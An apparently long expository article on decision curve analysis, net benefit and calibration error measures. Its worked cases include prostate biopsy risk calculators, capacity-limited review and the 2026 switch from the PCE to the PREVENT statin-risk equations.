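People who use the same classifier may have different thresholds. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin therefore proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold probability. To draw the curve, an analyst picks a threshold, treats every case with a predicted risk at or above it as positive, counts the true and false positives, and calculates net benefit. The analyst then repeats this for other thresholds and other models.

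The cut-off and the exchange rate change together along the curve, unlike in the table of two gates. If they don't match, the comparison can favor the wrong model. The 2021 biopsy example compared two risk models using outcome values that imply a cut-off of 10%. At cut-offs of 2.5% and 5%, the model with worse ranking and calibration scored higher. At 10%, the other model scored higher.

Every decision curve plot also has lines for the two defaults, acting on no one and acting on everyone. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. The net benefit of acting on everyone equals the base rate at a threshold of zero, where false positives carry no weight, and falls to zero where the threshold equals the base rate. At any threshold, the option with the highest line is best, even if its advantage is small, unless the difference is due to sampling error or the option is harder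 to run.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give an imaginary example of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. Doing a biopsy only on men who test positive would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, the marker's net benefit is 0.164, compared with 0.167 for doing a biopsy on everyone. At 20%, the marker has the higher net benefit, 0.095 compared with 0.063. The two strategies have equal net benefit at about 11%, so the marker helps only when patients and doctors are fairly reluctant to choose a biopsy.

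Dividing a difference in net benefit by t/(1 − t) converts it into interventions avoided. At a threshold t of 10%, a gain of 0.01 is equivalent to nine fewer needless biopsies per 100 men, with no extra cancers missed. This figure is often easier to discuss than net benefit when the current practice is to intervene on everyone.

The same calculation can include the cost of running the classifier. If a model needs an MRI scan, the analyst asks how many scans would be worth doing to find one cancer if the model were perfect. If the answer is 30, the analyst subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit at every threshold. A cheap replacement classifier can therefore have a higher net benefit even if it makes slightly more mistakes.

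Decision curves have a reputation for being hard to read. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues mention a respected epidemiologist who claimed to know only a couple of people who could explain them, and they suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". Some fields also rarely use decision curves, and Magouliotis and colleagues found few in heart surgery. In a comparison on a large national database, machine learning had only a modestly higher net benefit than the established score.

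### Two calculators for prostate cancer

A decision curve can change the question we ask when comparing classifiers, as a study of two prostate cancer risk calculators shows. In *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators*, Nam, Kattan and colleagues (2011) tested the calculators on 2,130 men who had a biopsy at one of five centres. Of these men, 867 (40.7%) had cancer. The Sunnybrook calculator had an AUC of 0.67, and the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) calculator had an AUC of 0.61.

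Sunnybrook ranked patients better, but its predicted risks were somewhat miscalibrated. In *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) use the study to show that these results tell a doctor little, because it is unclear whether the better ranking makes up for the miscalibration, or whether 0.61 is good enough. The decision curve showed more clearly that neither calculator had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man at thresholds below about 30%.

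The base rate makes this less surprising. At a threshold of 10%, a calculator improves on biopsying everyone only if fewer than 10% of the men it spares have cancer. A group with so little cancer is hard to find in a population where 41% have it. If a calculator spared 100 men and 15 of them had cancer, it would do more harm than good, because avoiding 85 needless biopsies would be worth only as much as finding about nine cancers.

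At thresholds below 30%, then, the difference of 0.06 in AUC gave doctors no reason to use either calculator. Above 30%, Sunnybrook was better. How much that matters depends on which thresholds are reasonable, and the method's inventors have given different ranges. In 2023 Vickers and colleagues wrote that few men would need a 30% risk of cancer before choosing a biopsy. But Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, had suggested a range of 10% to 40% for a similar decision. If that range applies here, Sunnybrook could have helped men with thresholds between 30% and 40%.

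The answer also depends on what counts as a case. Nam and colleagues' main result is about any cancer, including low-grade tumours that don't need treatment. For aggressive cancer alone, Sunnybrook had a higher net benefit than PCPT, starting at a threshold of 15%. All the men in the study had already been selected for biopsy. In a group with a lower base rate, more men would have a risk below the threshold, so using a calculator could spare more of them a biopsy.

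### Comparing gains at different thresholds

Machine-learning researchers developed a similar plot, the cost curve, which shows the average cost of errors where a decision curve shows benefit. The standard version assumes that the owner finds the best cut-off for each set of costs, which may be too optimistic. A variant called the Brier curve sets the cut-off equal to t, as a decision curve does. Its vertical axis is the Brier loss:

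Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/N + t × FP/N]

FN is the number of false negatives. Millard and Flach show that at any one threshold, the model with the lower Brier loss also has the higher net benefit, so using either curve leads to the same choice of model.

Net benefit and Brier loss do differ when comparing the sizes of gains at different thresholds. In an example by Millard and Flach, two models score the same 100 cases. At a threshold of 10%, the better model finds ten more harmful cases with no more false positives. At 90%, it makes ten fewer false positives and finds just as many harmful cases. The two gains are symmetrical, and Brier loss falls by 0.18 each time. Net benefit rises by 0.10 at the first threshold and by 0.90 at the second, because it is measured in units of true positives, and at 90% one false positive cancels out nine of them. Millard and Flach add that this distortion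 is smaller at the low thresholds common in medicine.

Brier losses are comparable across thresholds only if the costs of the two errors add up to the same total at every threshold, which may not be true of real decisions. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of patients with thresholds of 10% and 11%. Diagnosis hardly matters for the first group but is a matter of life and death for the second. A model's average performance over the two thresholds is a poor measure of its value unless the average gives the second group far more weight.

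Averaging over every threshold from 0% to 100% also gives thresholds that nobody would use as much weight as those that people do use. The ordinary Brier score does this, because it is the area under the Brier curve. Flores and colleagues restrict the average to a plausible range. They raise every predicted risk below the range to its lower end, reduce every one above it to its upper end, and calculate the score with a correction. Differences between predictions on the same side of the range disappear, because they can't change a decision at any threshold inside it.

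They tested this on the decision to offer tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Sources disagree on whether the minimum risk for offering it should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the four models had been trained with a focus on the 2% threshold. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score when the Brier score was restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. The other three tied on the restricted score, although their AUCs ranged from 0.574 to 0.606.

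### One score, several interventions

A single risk score often triggers more than one intervention. An English doctor may use a heart-risk score to recommend exercise at one level and statins at another, and a chatbot company may use one score to decide which requests to review and which to block. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues explain that the net benefits at the two thresholds should not be added together, because the first is in units of patients correctly given exercise advice and the second in units of patients correctly given statins, and these are not worth the same.

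The sum must weight each intervention's net benefit by how much good that intervention does relative to the others. Suppose one model has a net benefit of 0.030 for statins and 0.050 for lifestyle advice, and another has 0.034 and 0.044. The first model has the higher unweighted sum, 0.080 to 0.078. If advice does half as much good as statins, the weighted sums are 0.055 and 0.056, and the second model is better.

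When the interventions are too many to list, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues replace the separate weights with a curve that shows how much each threshold matters. For heart-disease care other than statins, they consulted a clinician and chose a curve that peaks at 10% and declines below it, because doctors try other measures more intensively as a patient's risk approaches the threshold for statins. The ordinary Brier score corresponds to a curve that peaks at 50%, far from most medical thresholds.

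### When the number of interventions is fixed

So far, the gate could act on every case that warranted it. But a hospital may have only 20 intensive-care beds, and a review team may have time for only 200 conversations a day. If there is capacity for K cases, the gate acts on the K cases with the highest scores, and the cut-off is the lowest score among them. This cut-off changes from day to day, depending on which cases arrive.

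With K fixed, every false positive takes the place of a possible true positive. The number of false positives is K − TP, so net benefit becomes

[TP − (K − TP) × t/(1 − t)]/N

When K is fixed, net benefit rises with the number of true positives (TP) at any threshold t. People who disagree about the threshold will therefore still agree that the better model is the one that puts more harmful cases in the top K. Only the order of the scores matters, so getting every risk wrong by the same factor leaves the top K unchanged.

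The threshold still determines whether to use the whole budget. On a quiet day, the 200th riskiest conversation may have a risk below t, in which case it isn't worth reviewing.

Ranking matters much more when the budget is fixed. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models that predict which patients will return to hospital, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.73. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients under either model, but the model with the higher AUC correctly predicted many more readmissions and saved significantly more money.

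A floating cut-off also makes decision equivalence more fragile. In the earlier example of eight cases, both models flagged the same four at a cut-off of 0.5, so a team that can review four cases would review the same ones with either model. If a reviewer is ill and the team can review only three, it would get three harmful cases from Model A, but one of the three from Model B would be harmless. An organization with a floating cut-off should therefore compare two models over the full range of budgets it expects. According to Flores and colleagues, the AUC is a reasonable summary if the budget could be almost anything. When there is no budget, using the AUC amounts to judging each model at exchange rates that depend on the model's own scores.

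### Disagreement about the threshold

The main objection to net benefit is that nobody agrees on the threshold t. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reviews the diagnosis of a dangerous brain infection and finds no consensus even on how to determine the treatment threshold, despite several attempts. It also notes that the threshold changes with how ill the patient is and how individual doctors weigh the risks. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how far thresholds vary between diseases. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

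Anyone who uses a classifier has to choose a cut-off, and that choice implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. A company that blocks every request with a calibrated risk of 10% or more is accepting up to nine wrongful blocks to stop one harmful request, even if no one has stated that ratio.

A range of thresholds is often enough to choose a model. In a 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues, a urologist explains how to find that range for prostate biopsies. The urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means a threshold of 10%, and knows colleagues who would act at 6% or 7%. The urologist says nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might wait until their risk reached 15%, but few would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. If one model has the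 highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20%, doctors and patients can disagree about the threshold and still choose the same model.

The reply fails when the curves cross inside the range. In the chatbot example, people whose thresholds lie between 1% and 5% should all choose Gate A. If their thresholds run from 3% to 10%, some should choose Gate A and others Gate B. More data would locate the crossing point more precisely, but each person's choice would still depend on how many wrongful blocks they would accept to stop one harmful request.

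## What calibration errors do to decisions

A threshold probability is a true risk, but a gate can use only scores. If the scores are well calibrated, the owner can set the cut-off equal to the threshold and get the highest net benefit those scores allow. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the same cut-off may lead to wrong actions.

Suppose the cut-off and the threshold are both 0.5. A classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a group of cases of which 70% are harmful. The score is off by 20 percentage points, but the gate still makes the right decision because 0.9 and 0.7 are both above 0.5. Another group gets a score of 0.45, and 55% of its cases are harmful. This error is only 10 points, but it causes the gate to let through cases it should act on.

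The cost of such a mistake depends on how far the true risk is from the threshold. With the weights used in net benefit, acting on a case with true risk p is worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). A wrong action therefore costs

loss per case = |p − t|/(1 − t)

In the second group the loss is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 true positives per case. If 95% of the cases scored 0.45 were harmful, the loss would be 0.9. An error changes the action only if it is at least as large as the distance from p to t, so the loss can't exceed the calibration error divided by 1 − t.

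### When a miscalibrated model is worse than no model

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated populations of 500,000 cases to find out how much damage miscalibration does. Each model used a single measurement, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.998, and the base rate was 1%, 20% or 70%. Because they had created the data, they knew every true risk. They started from perfectly calibrated scores and distorted them in four ways:

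- Overestimation makes the risks too high.
- Underestimation makes them too low.
- Overfitting makes them too extreme, so low risks are too low and high risks too high.
- Underfitting pulls them too close to the middle.

All four distortions change net benefit, but they don't change the AUC because they keep the cases in the same order. The table applies the formulas behind the simulation to a base rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.76. A predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 23% in the "too low" row and 4% in the "too high" row.

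| Net benefit per 100 cases | Threshold 10% | Threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Scores too low | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Scores too high | 11.7 | −2.9 |
| Act on everyone | 11.1 | −33.3 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the model with low scores is worse than acting on everyone, while the model with high scores is still slightly better. At 40%, the model with high scores is worse than acting on no one.

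When the threshold is below the base rate, acting on everyone is the better default, so the danger is sparing cases that only look safe. This happens when scores are too low. When scores are too high, the gate spares too few cases, but the ones it spares really are low-risk. When the threshold is above the base rate, the danger is acting on cases that only look risky.

Overfitting can cause both problems. In the simulations, underfitting never made a model worse than a default, because it pushes the gate towards whichever default is better. Van Calster and Vickers also found that miscalibration mattered less when the AUC was high or the threshold was close to the base rate.

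The same pattern appears in real data. The Sunnybrook prostate calculator did worse than biopsying every man at some low thresholds because it underestimated risk there. Van Calster and Vickers also built a model to predict whether the lymph-node tissue remaining after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, in which case removing it surgically would bring no benefit. They developed the model on 150 patients in Norway, where 52% had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where 27% did.

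The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predicted risks were too extreme. Using the model was worse than assuming that every patient's tissue was benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than assuming that no patient's tissue was benign between 65% and 90%. After the researchers recalibrated the model to the Indiana data, it was no longer worse than either assumption at those thresholds.

Miscalibration can also reverse a comparison between two models. In another simulation, adding a marker raised a model's AUC from 0.76 to 0.79, but when the model with the marker was miscalibrated, the model without it had the higher net benefit at some thresholds. The opposite bias, in favor of the new model, arises when researchers fit that model to local data and compare it with an old model taken from elsewhere. Some of the new model's advantage may then come from better calibration, which the old model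 could also have gained from an update.

### Moving the cut-off to allow for errors

If the owner knows which way the scores are wrong, the obvious remedy is to recalibrate them. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider an owner who knows only how large the errors might be. They define the regret of a cut-off as the net benefit lost compared with the best cut-off in hindsight, then look for the cut-off whose worst-case regret is smallest.

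Suppose a gate should act when the true risk is above 5%, but its scores may be wrong by up to 8 points. A score of 4% is below the threshold, but the true risk could be anything from 0% to 12%. If the gate doesn't act, the true risk could be as much as 7 points above the threshold. If it acts, the true risk could be at most 5 points below the threshold, so acting is safer. At a score of 2%, the true risk could be between 0% and 10%, which makes the two possible mistakes equally bad, so 2% is the best cut-off.

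In general, if no score is wrong by more than α, the best cut-off is:

- t, when t is between α and 1 − α
- 2t − α, when t is between α/2 and α
- 0, when t is below α/2, so the gate acts on everyone

The rule is reversed near 100%. Possible errors are asymmetrical near both ends of the range because a risk can't be below 0% or above 100%. In the middle range they are symmetrical, so there is no reason to move the cut-off.

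The adjustment is larger if the owner can limit only the average error, since a few cases can have large errors even when the average is small. At a threshold of 5%, a maximum error of 5.1 points lowers the cut-off to 4.9%, while an average error of 5.1 points lowers it to 3.1%. Two classifiers with the same intervention and costs may therefore need different cut-offs if one is less trustworthy, especially when the threshold is low.

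Rothblum and Yona tested adjusted cut-offs on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. The adjustment helped when the model had little training data. With more data, allowing for a large error did more harm than good. They also tested one model separately on patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. Adjusting the cut-off to allow for an average error of 20 points removed almost all of that harm.

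### What calibration promises to every decision-maker

So far the threshold has been known. But a company may sell the same risk scores to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and costs, or a hospital may use an old score for a new drug. Perfect calibration is valuable in these cases because its guarantee doesn't depend on the decision.

If the scores are calibrated, 10% of the patients with a score of 10% have the disease. A doctor who sees only the score can't tell these patients apart, so treating them does more good than harm on average exactly when the doctor's threshold is below 10%. The same reasoning applies to every other score, so whatever the threshold, no rule based on the score alone does better than treating patients whose score is at or above it.

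Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove this for decisions with any number of possible actions. They also prove the converse, that if trusting the scores is the best policy for every possible decision, the scores must be perfectly calibrated.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with a second one, "no surprises". Under the second, a hospital that treats 1,000 patients whose score is 10% can expect about 100 of them to have the disease, so it can work out the average result of its policy in advance. This helps when the true outcomes arrive years later or never.

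### How much an imperfect score can cost

Real scores are never perfectly calibrated, so a buyer needs to know how much the remaining error could worsen decisions. A useful measure of that error must put an upper bound on the loss from trusting the scores and be possible to estimate from a finite sample, but meeting both requirements has proved surprisingly hard.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average over all cases of the gap between a case's score and the observed frequency of the outcome at that score. If a false positive has a loss of t and a false negative has a loss of 1 − t, choosing the wrong action at a score adds an expected loss of |p − t|, where p is the observed frequency at that score. This is never larger than the gap, so the average added loss at any threshold t is at most the ECE.

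The loss from miscalibrated predictions can be much smaller than the expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which half the predictions are 0.4, where the true frequency is 0.2, and half are 0.6, where it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the errors don't change any decisions, so there is no loss. At a cut-off of 0.3, the gate acts on the first group when it shouldn't, which reduces net benefit by 0.07 per case.

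Hu and Wu defined Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the most average payoff a decision-maker could lose by trusting a classifier's scores instead of replacing each score with how often the outcome occurred among cases given that score. The maximum is taken over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. CDL is at least the square of the expected calibration error (ECE) and at most twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.01 means a worst-case loss between 0.0001 and 0.02.

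Neither measure can generally be estimated when scores can take any value, because almost every case has its own score and the observed frequency for a single case is either 0 or 1. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example with perfectly calibrated scores spread between 1/3 and 2/3. The true CDL is zero, but the CDL calculated from a sample of any size is at least 1/9, because someone with hindsight could replace each score with the actual outcome.

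The usual remedy for ECE is to sort scores into bins, but the result can depend on the number of bins. Gopalan and Hu give an example in which harmless cases score just below 0.5 and harmful ones just above. The binned ECE is zero with an odd number of bins and nearly 0.5 with an even number.

An alternative is to measure how far the scores are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. This distance can be estimated, but a small distance doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works like this. Of 100 cases, 75 are harmful. A model scores the harmful ones at 74.9% and the harmless ones at 75.1%. Changing each score by a tenth of a point would give every case 75%, which is perfectly calibrated. But with the original scores and a cut-off of 75%, the gate acts on all 25 harmless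 cases and none of the harmful ones.

### Measures that work on a finite sample

Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which is based on the errors within ranges of scores. The error for a range is the difference between the sum of its predicted risks and its number of harmful cases, divided by the total number of cases in all ranges. If 200 of 1,000 cases score between 60% and 80%, their predicted risks might add up to 140 when only 120 of them are harmful. The error for that range is then 20/1,000, or 0.02. Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest such error over all possible ranges.

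With the same costs as before, a decision-maker could gain at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error by adjusting the scores without reversing their order. Preserving the order is a reasonable restriction for a gate with one cut-off, where such an adjustment amounts to moving the cut-off. Rossellini and colleagues point out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

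The estimate becomes more precise in proportion to the square root of the sample size, however the scores are distributed. But the proven margins of error are wide, so guaranteeing an estimate within 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about five million cases with known outcomes. The actual error is probably much smaller than the proven margin in most samples.

The same analysis supports recalibrating with isotonic regression rather than Platt scaling. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to outcomes, and with enough data it makes the Cutoff Calibration Error as small as desired. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, so if the true relation has a different shape, the scores can stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

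*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) develops a testable measure of calibration by limiting the decisions it considers. The paper studies classifiers that choose among many categories, such as skin diseases. Testing full calibration for these classifiers means checking every combination of predicted probabilities, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of categories.

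Their alternative, decision calibration, applies to a chosen set of decision-makers. For each of them, the average loss calculated from the predictions must equal the average loss they would actually suffer, whether they use their own decision rule or that of anyone else in the set. Each decision-maker then knows their average loss in advance and can't reduce it by switching to another rule from the set.

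If everyone in the set chooses among at most K actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of categories. This is because a decision with K actions divides the predictions into only K regions, and the predictions need only be right on average within each region. A gate with a known cut-off therefore needs two checks, one above the cut-off and one below.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on images of skin lesions from seven categories, with a hypothetical hospital choosing whether to treat. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the predictions. Afterwards, the two almost matched. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday images, recalibration helped less when there were 1,000 categories.

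Gopalan and colleagues later clarified how far such restrictions can be relaxed. They show that the gain can be estimated for order-preserving adjustments, and for some that reverse the order a limited number of times. But no finite sample is enough if the decision-maker may use any smooth adjustment, meaning one that changes nearby scores by similar amounts, because a smooth curve can still cross a cut-off any number of times.

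Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this problem by having decision-makers round the scores before acting on them. They prove that no measure can both be reliably estimated and limit the loss from acting on exact scores, compared with every possible adjustment of those scores. With rounded scores, a measure can do both. The loss from acting on rounded scores is at most four times their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, whose estimation error shrinks almost as fast as that of Cutoff Calibration Error.

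If the measured error is 0.05, the method rounds to multiples of 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. Rounding this coarse may be fine for a cut-off of 50%, but it removes most of the information that a gate with a cut-off of 1% needs.

Low thresholds and rare harms are a problem for the other measures too, because their guarantees are about average losses. In the earlier chatbot example, 1% of requests were harmful. If letting a harmful request through counts as a loss of 1, a gate that blocks nothing has an average loss of at most 0.01 per request. A guarantee that miscalibration adds no more than 0.02 to the average loss per request would hold even for that gate.

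### Calibrated scores can still lead to different decisions

Even perfect calibration doesn't make two classifiers interchangeable. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecast can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% while another puts it at 30%. Both can be right on average, because each forecast groups tomorrow with a different set of days.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Classifier A gives every request a score of 10%. Classifier B gives 200 requests a score of 40%, and 80 of them are harmful. It gives the other 800 a score of 2.5%, and 20 of those are harmful. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated.

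| Threshold and cut-off | A blocks | B blocks | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 200 | 52.6 | 73.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 200 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The net benefits are per 1,000 requests. At the 1% and 50% thresholds, the extra information in B's scores is useless because both classifiers lead to the same decisions. They disagree on 800 requests at 5% and on 200 at 20%. Both would pass a calibration test, so the test would not reveal this difference.

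Two calibrated classifiers can also be equally informative and still disagree. A calibrated Classifier C could give the same scores as B in the same proportions, but base them on the user's account history instead of the text of the request. B and C would then have the same net benefit at every threshold, but they may block different requests, as two gates with the same confusion matrix can.

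## A worked case of two heart-risk equations

In 2026 American cardiologists replaced the equations they use to decide which patients to advise to take a statin. The old and new equations rank patients about equally well, but the new ones estimate much lower risks. The guideline that adopted them also lowered the cut-offs, so we can separate the effect of changing the equations from that of changing the cut-offs.

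Both sets of equations estimate a person's risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. The older set, the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), dates from 2013, and the American Heart Association published PREVENT to replace it in 2023. PREVENT leaves out race, which the PCE included, and adds kidney function. Doctors can also enter a measure of blood sugar, the level of protein in the urine and how deprived the patient's neighborhood is.

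### Keeping the old cut-off

Under the earlier guidance, a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more was the usual point for recommending a statin. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) tested what would happen if doctors switched from the PCE to PREVENT but kept that cut-off. It used records from 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose eligibility depended on their risk score. Their average risk was 7.5% with the PCE and 3.6% with PREVENT.

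Of these patients, 36,430 were not taking a statin. The number eligible for one fell from 9,541 to 2,079, a drop of 78.2%, with 7,483 patients losing eligibility and 21 gaining it. This one-sided shift suggests that the equations differ more in the scale of their risk estimates than in how they rank patients.

Two equations can have similar AUCs and still place many people on different sides of a cut-off. *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* (2026) compared how well the equations identified people in Brazil with calcium deposits in the heart's arteries. The AUCs were 0.78 for PREVENT and 0.79 for the PCE, yet 24.6% of participants were above the 7.5% cut-off with the PCE and below it with PREVENT.

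Some patients whose risk fell only slightly were more likely to lose eligibility than those whose risk fell most. At Vanderbilt, the average risk of patients aged 70 to 75 fell from 18.8% to 8.1%, which left many of them above the 7.5% cut-off. The average for those aged 40 to 49 fell by less than one percentage point, but their eligibility fell by 97.8% because the few who had been eligible were mostly just above the cut-off.

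Wright and colleagues describe two views of the drop. Some doctors welcome it, because the PCE overestimated risk and statins have side effects. Others want a lower cut-off, because trials show a benefit at ten-year risks as low as 3% to 5%. According to an earlier projection, keeping the old cut-off for both statins and blood-pressure drugs would lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks over ten years.

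The dispute is partly about what the old 7.5% threshold meant. If patients with a PCE score of 7.5% had an actual risk of 4% or 5%, doctors had been treating people at that lower risk. Keeping the 7.5% threshold with a better calibrated model would then require a higher actual risk for treatment, although nobody had found statins to be less worthwhile.

### Choosing the new cut-offs

*Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reassesses when a statin does more good than harm. It assumes that a moderate dose lowers the risk of a heart attack or stroke by 35%. For a person with a ten-year risk of 3%, that is a reduction of about one percentage point, so roughly 95 people need treatment to prevent one event. Treating that many people also causes about one new case of diabetes, the most common serious side effect. These cases occur mostly in people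 who were already close to having diabetes.

The threshold probability is therefore about 3% if a new case of diabetes is as bad as a heart attack or stroke. The committee acknowledges that the two are not equally severe. If diabetes is half as bad, the threshold is about 1.5%. High doses prevent more events but also cause more diabetes, and their break-even point is about 7%.

The 2013 committee used the same approach but told doctors to start considering a statin at a PCE score of 5%, because it suspected that the PCE overestimated risk. The 2026 committee saw no need to allow for overestimation with PREVENT and set the starting point at 3%.

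The committee also drew up a "crosswalk" between the two scales. PREVENT's estimates are generally 40% to 50% lower for the same patient, so the committee treated PCE cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20% as roughly equivalent to PREVENT cut-offs of 3%, 5% and 10%. It found that, among 70 million American adults whose eligibility depended on their risk score, the PCE at 5% would select 26 million and PREVENT at 3% would select 25 million.

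Khan and Eaton summarize the resulting rule in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Doctors should recommend a statin at a PREVENT risk of 5% or more, and can reasonably offer one at 3% to 5% after discussing it with the patient. The rule lowered the main cut-off from 7.5% to 5%.

The head counts don't show whether the old and new gates select the same people. Finding out requires a study that records both scores and the later outcome for every person.

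### The two gates on the same 6,098 people

*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA). Between 2000 and 2002, MESA enrolled adults aged 45 to 84 with no known heart disease or stroke in six American cities. Over a median of ten years, 366 of the 6,098 people in the analysis had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease.

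The C-statistic was 0.730 for the PCE and 0.727 for PREVENT, a difference well within sampling error. Calibration was very different: across the four risk categories, the number of events was 0.50 to 0.64 times what the PCE predicted and 0.81 to 1.15 times what PREVENT predicted. Part of the reason may be that the PCE was developed with data from about 25,000 people in older studies, while PREVENT used data from about three million patients seen more recently.

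With each equation at its own cut-off, 55.2% of people were advised to take a statin under the PCE and 50.4% under PREVENT. The table combines the study's risk categories to show who these people were, with the number of later events in brackets.

| | PREVENT 5% or more | PREVENT below 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE 7.5% or more | 2,858 (288) | 506 (25) | 3,364 (313) |
| PCE below 7.5% | 215 (12) | 2,519 (41) | 2,734 (53) |
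| Total | 3,073 (300) | 3,025 (66) | 6,098 (366) |

With the switch, 506 people lose the advice and 215 others gain it, so the disagreement rate is 721 out of 6,098, or 11.8%. Counting every change of risk category, 997 people move down and 798 move up. Of these 1,795 people, 127 skip at least one category and the rest move to a neighboring one.

The same counts are enough to calculate net benefit. The PCE gate has 313 true positives and 3,051 false positives, and the PREVENT gate has 300 true positives and 2,773 false positives. The net benefits in the next table come from applying the standard formula to the study's crude event counts, without adjusting for people who left the study early. These net benefits are not results from Murphy and colleagues.

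| Threshold probability | PCE at 7.5% | PREVENT at 5% | Statins for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35.9 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
| 4.5% | 27.8 | 27.8 | 15.7 |
| 5% | 25.0 | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| 7.5% | 10.8 | 12.3 | −16.2 |

Per 1,000 people, the PREVENT gate flags 13 fewer people who went on to have an event and 278 fewer who did not. The two gates are equally good at the threshold t where 13 = 278 × t/(1 − t), which is about 4.5%. The PCE gate is better at lower thresholds and the PREVENT gate at higher ones.

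At a 5% threshold, PREVENT's lead is about 0.3 per 1,000 people, equivalent to five fewer needless prescriptions. At 7.5%, the lead is about 1.6 per 1,000 before rounding, equivalent to 19 fewer needless prescriptions. Sampling error is larger than either lead. At 5%, a rough 95% interval runs from a lead of 1.7 per 1,000 for the PCE to a lead of 2.3 per 1,000 for PREVENT.

The gates disagree about many people but have similar net benefit because the average risk of those people is near the threshold, where giving or withholding the advice makes little difference to net benefit. Of the 506 people who lost the advice, 4.9% had an event, compared with 5.6% of the 215 who gained it.

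### How much of the difference the cut-off explains

If both equations used a cut-off of 5%, the PCE would select 4,104 people in MESA and PREVENT would select 3,073. They would disagree about 1,151 people (18.9%), of whom 1,091 would be selected only by the PCE. At a threshold of 5%, PREVENT's net benefit would be higher by about 2.7 per 1,000.

Raising the PCE cut-off to 7.5% removes about nine-tenths of that gap. Most of PREVENT's advantage at a shared cut-off of 5% therefore comes from better calibration, and a hospital that kept the PCE could have largely matched it by using a different cut-off. The two equations are nearly equivalent when the PCE is used at 7.5% and PREVENT at 5%, but not when they share a cut-off.

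Adjusting the cut-off does much less to make the equations choose the same people. If the PCE cut-off rose further, until both equations selected 3,073 people, the 215 people whom only PREVENT selects would still be below it. For the totals to match, PCE would have to select at least 215 people whom PREVENT does not. At least 430 people, or 7%, would therefore still get different advice, because the equations rank them differently.

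The other two pairs in the guideline's crosswalk give similar results in MESA. Later events are again in brackets.

| Cut-offs | PCE selects | PREVENT selects | Different decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE 5%, PREVENT 3% | 4,104 (336) | 4,163 (340) | 615 (10.1%) |
| PCE 7.5%, PREVENT 5% | 3,364 (313) | 3,073 (300) | 721 (11.8%) |
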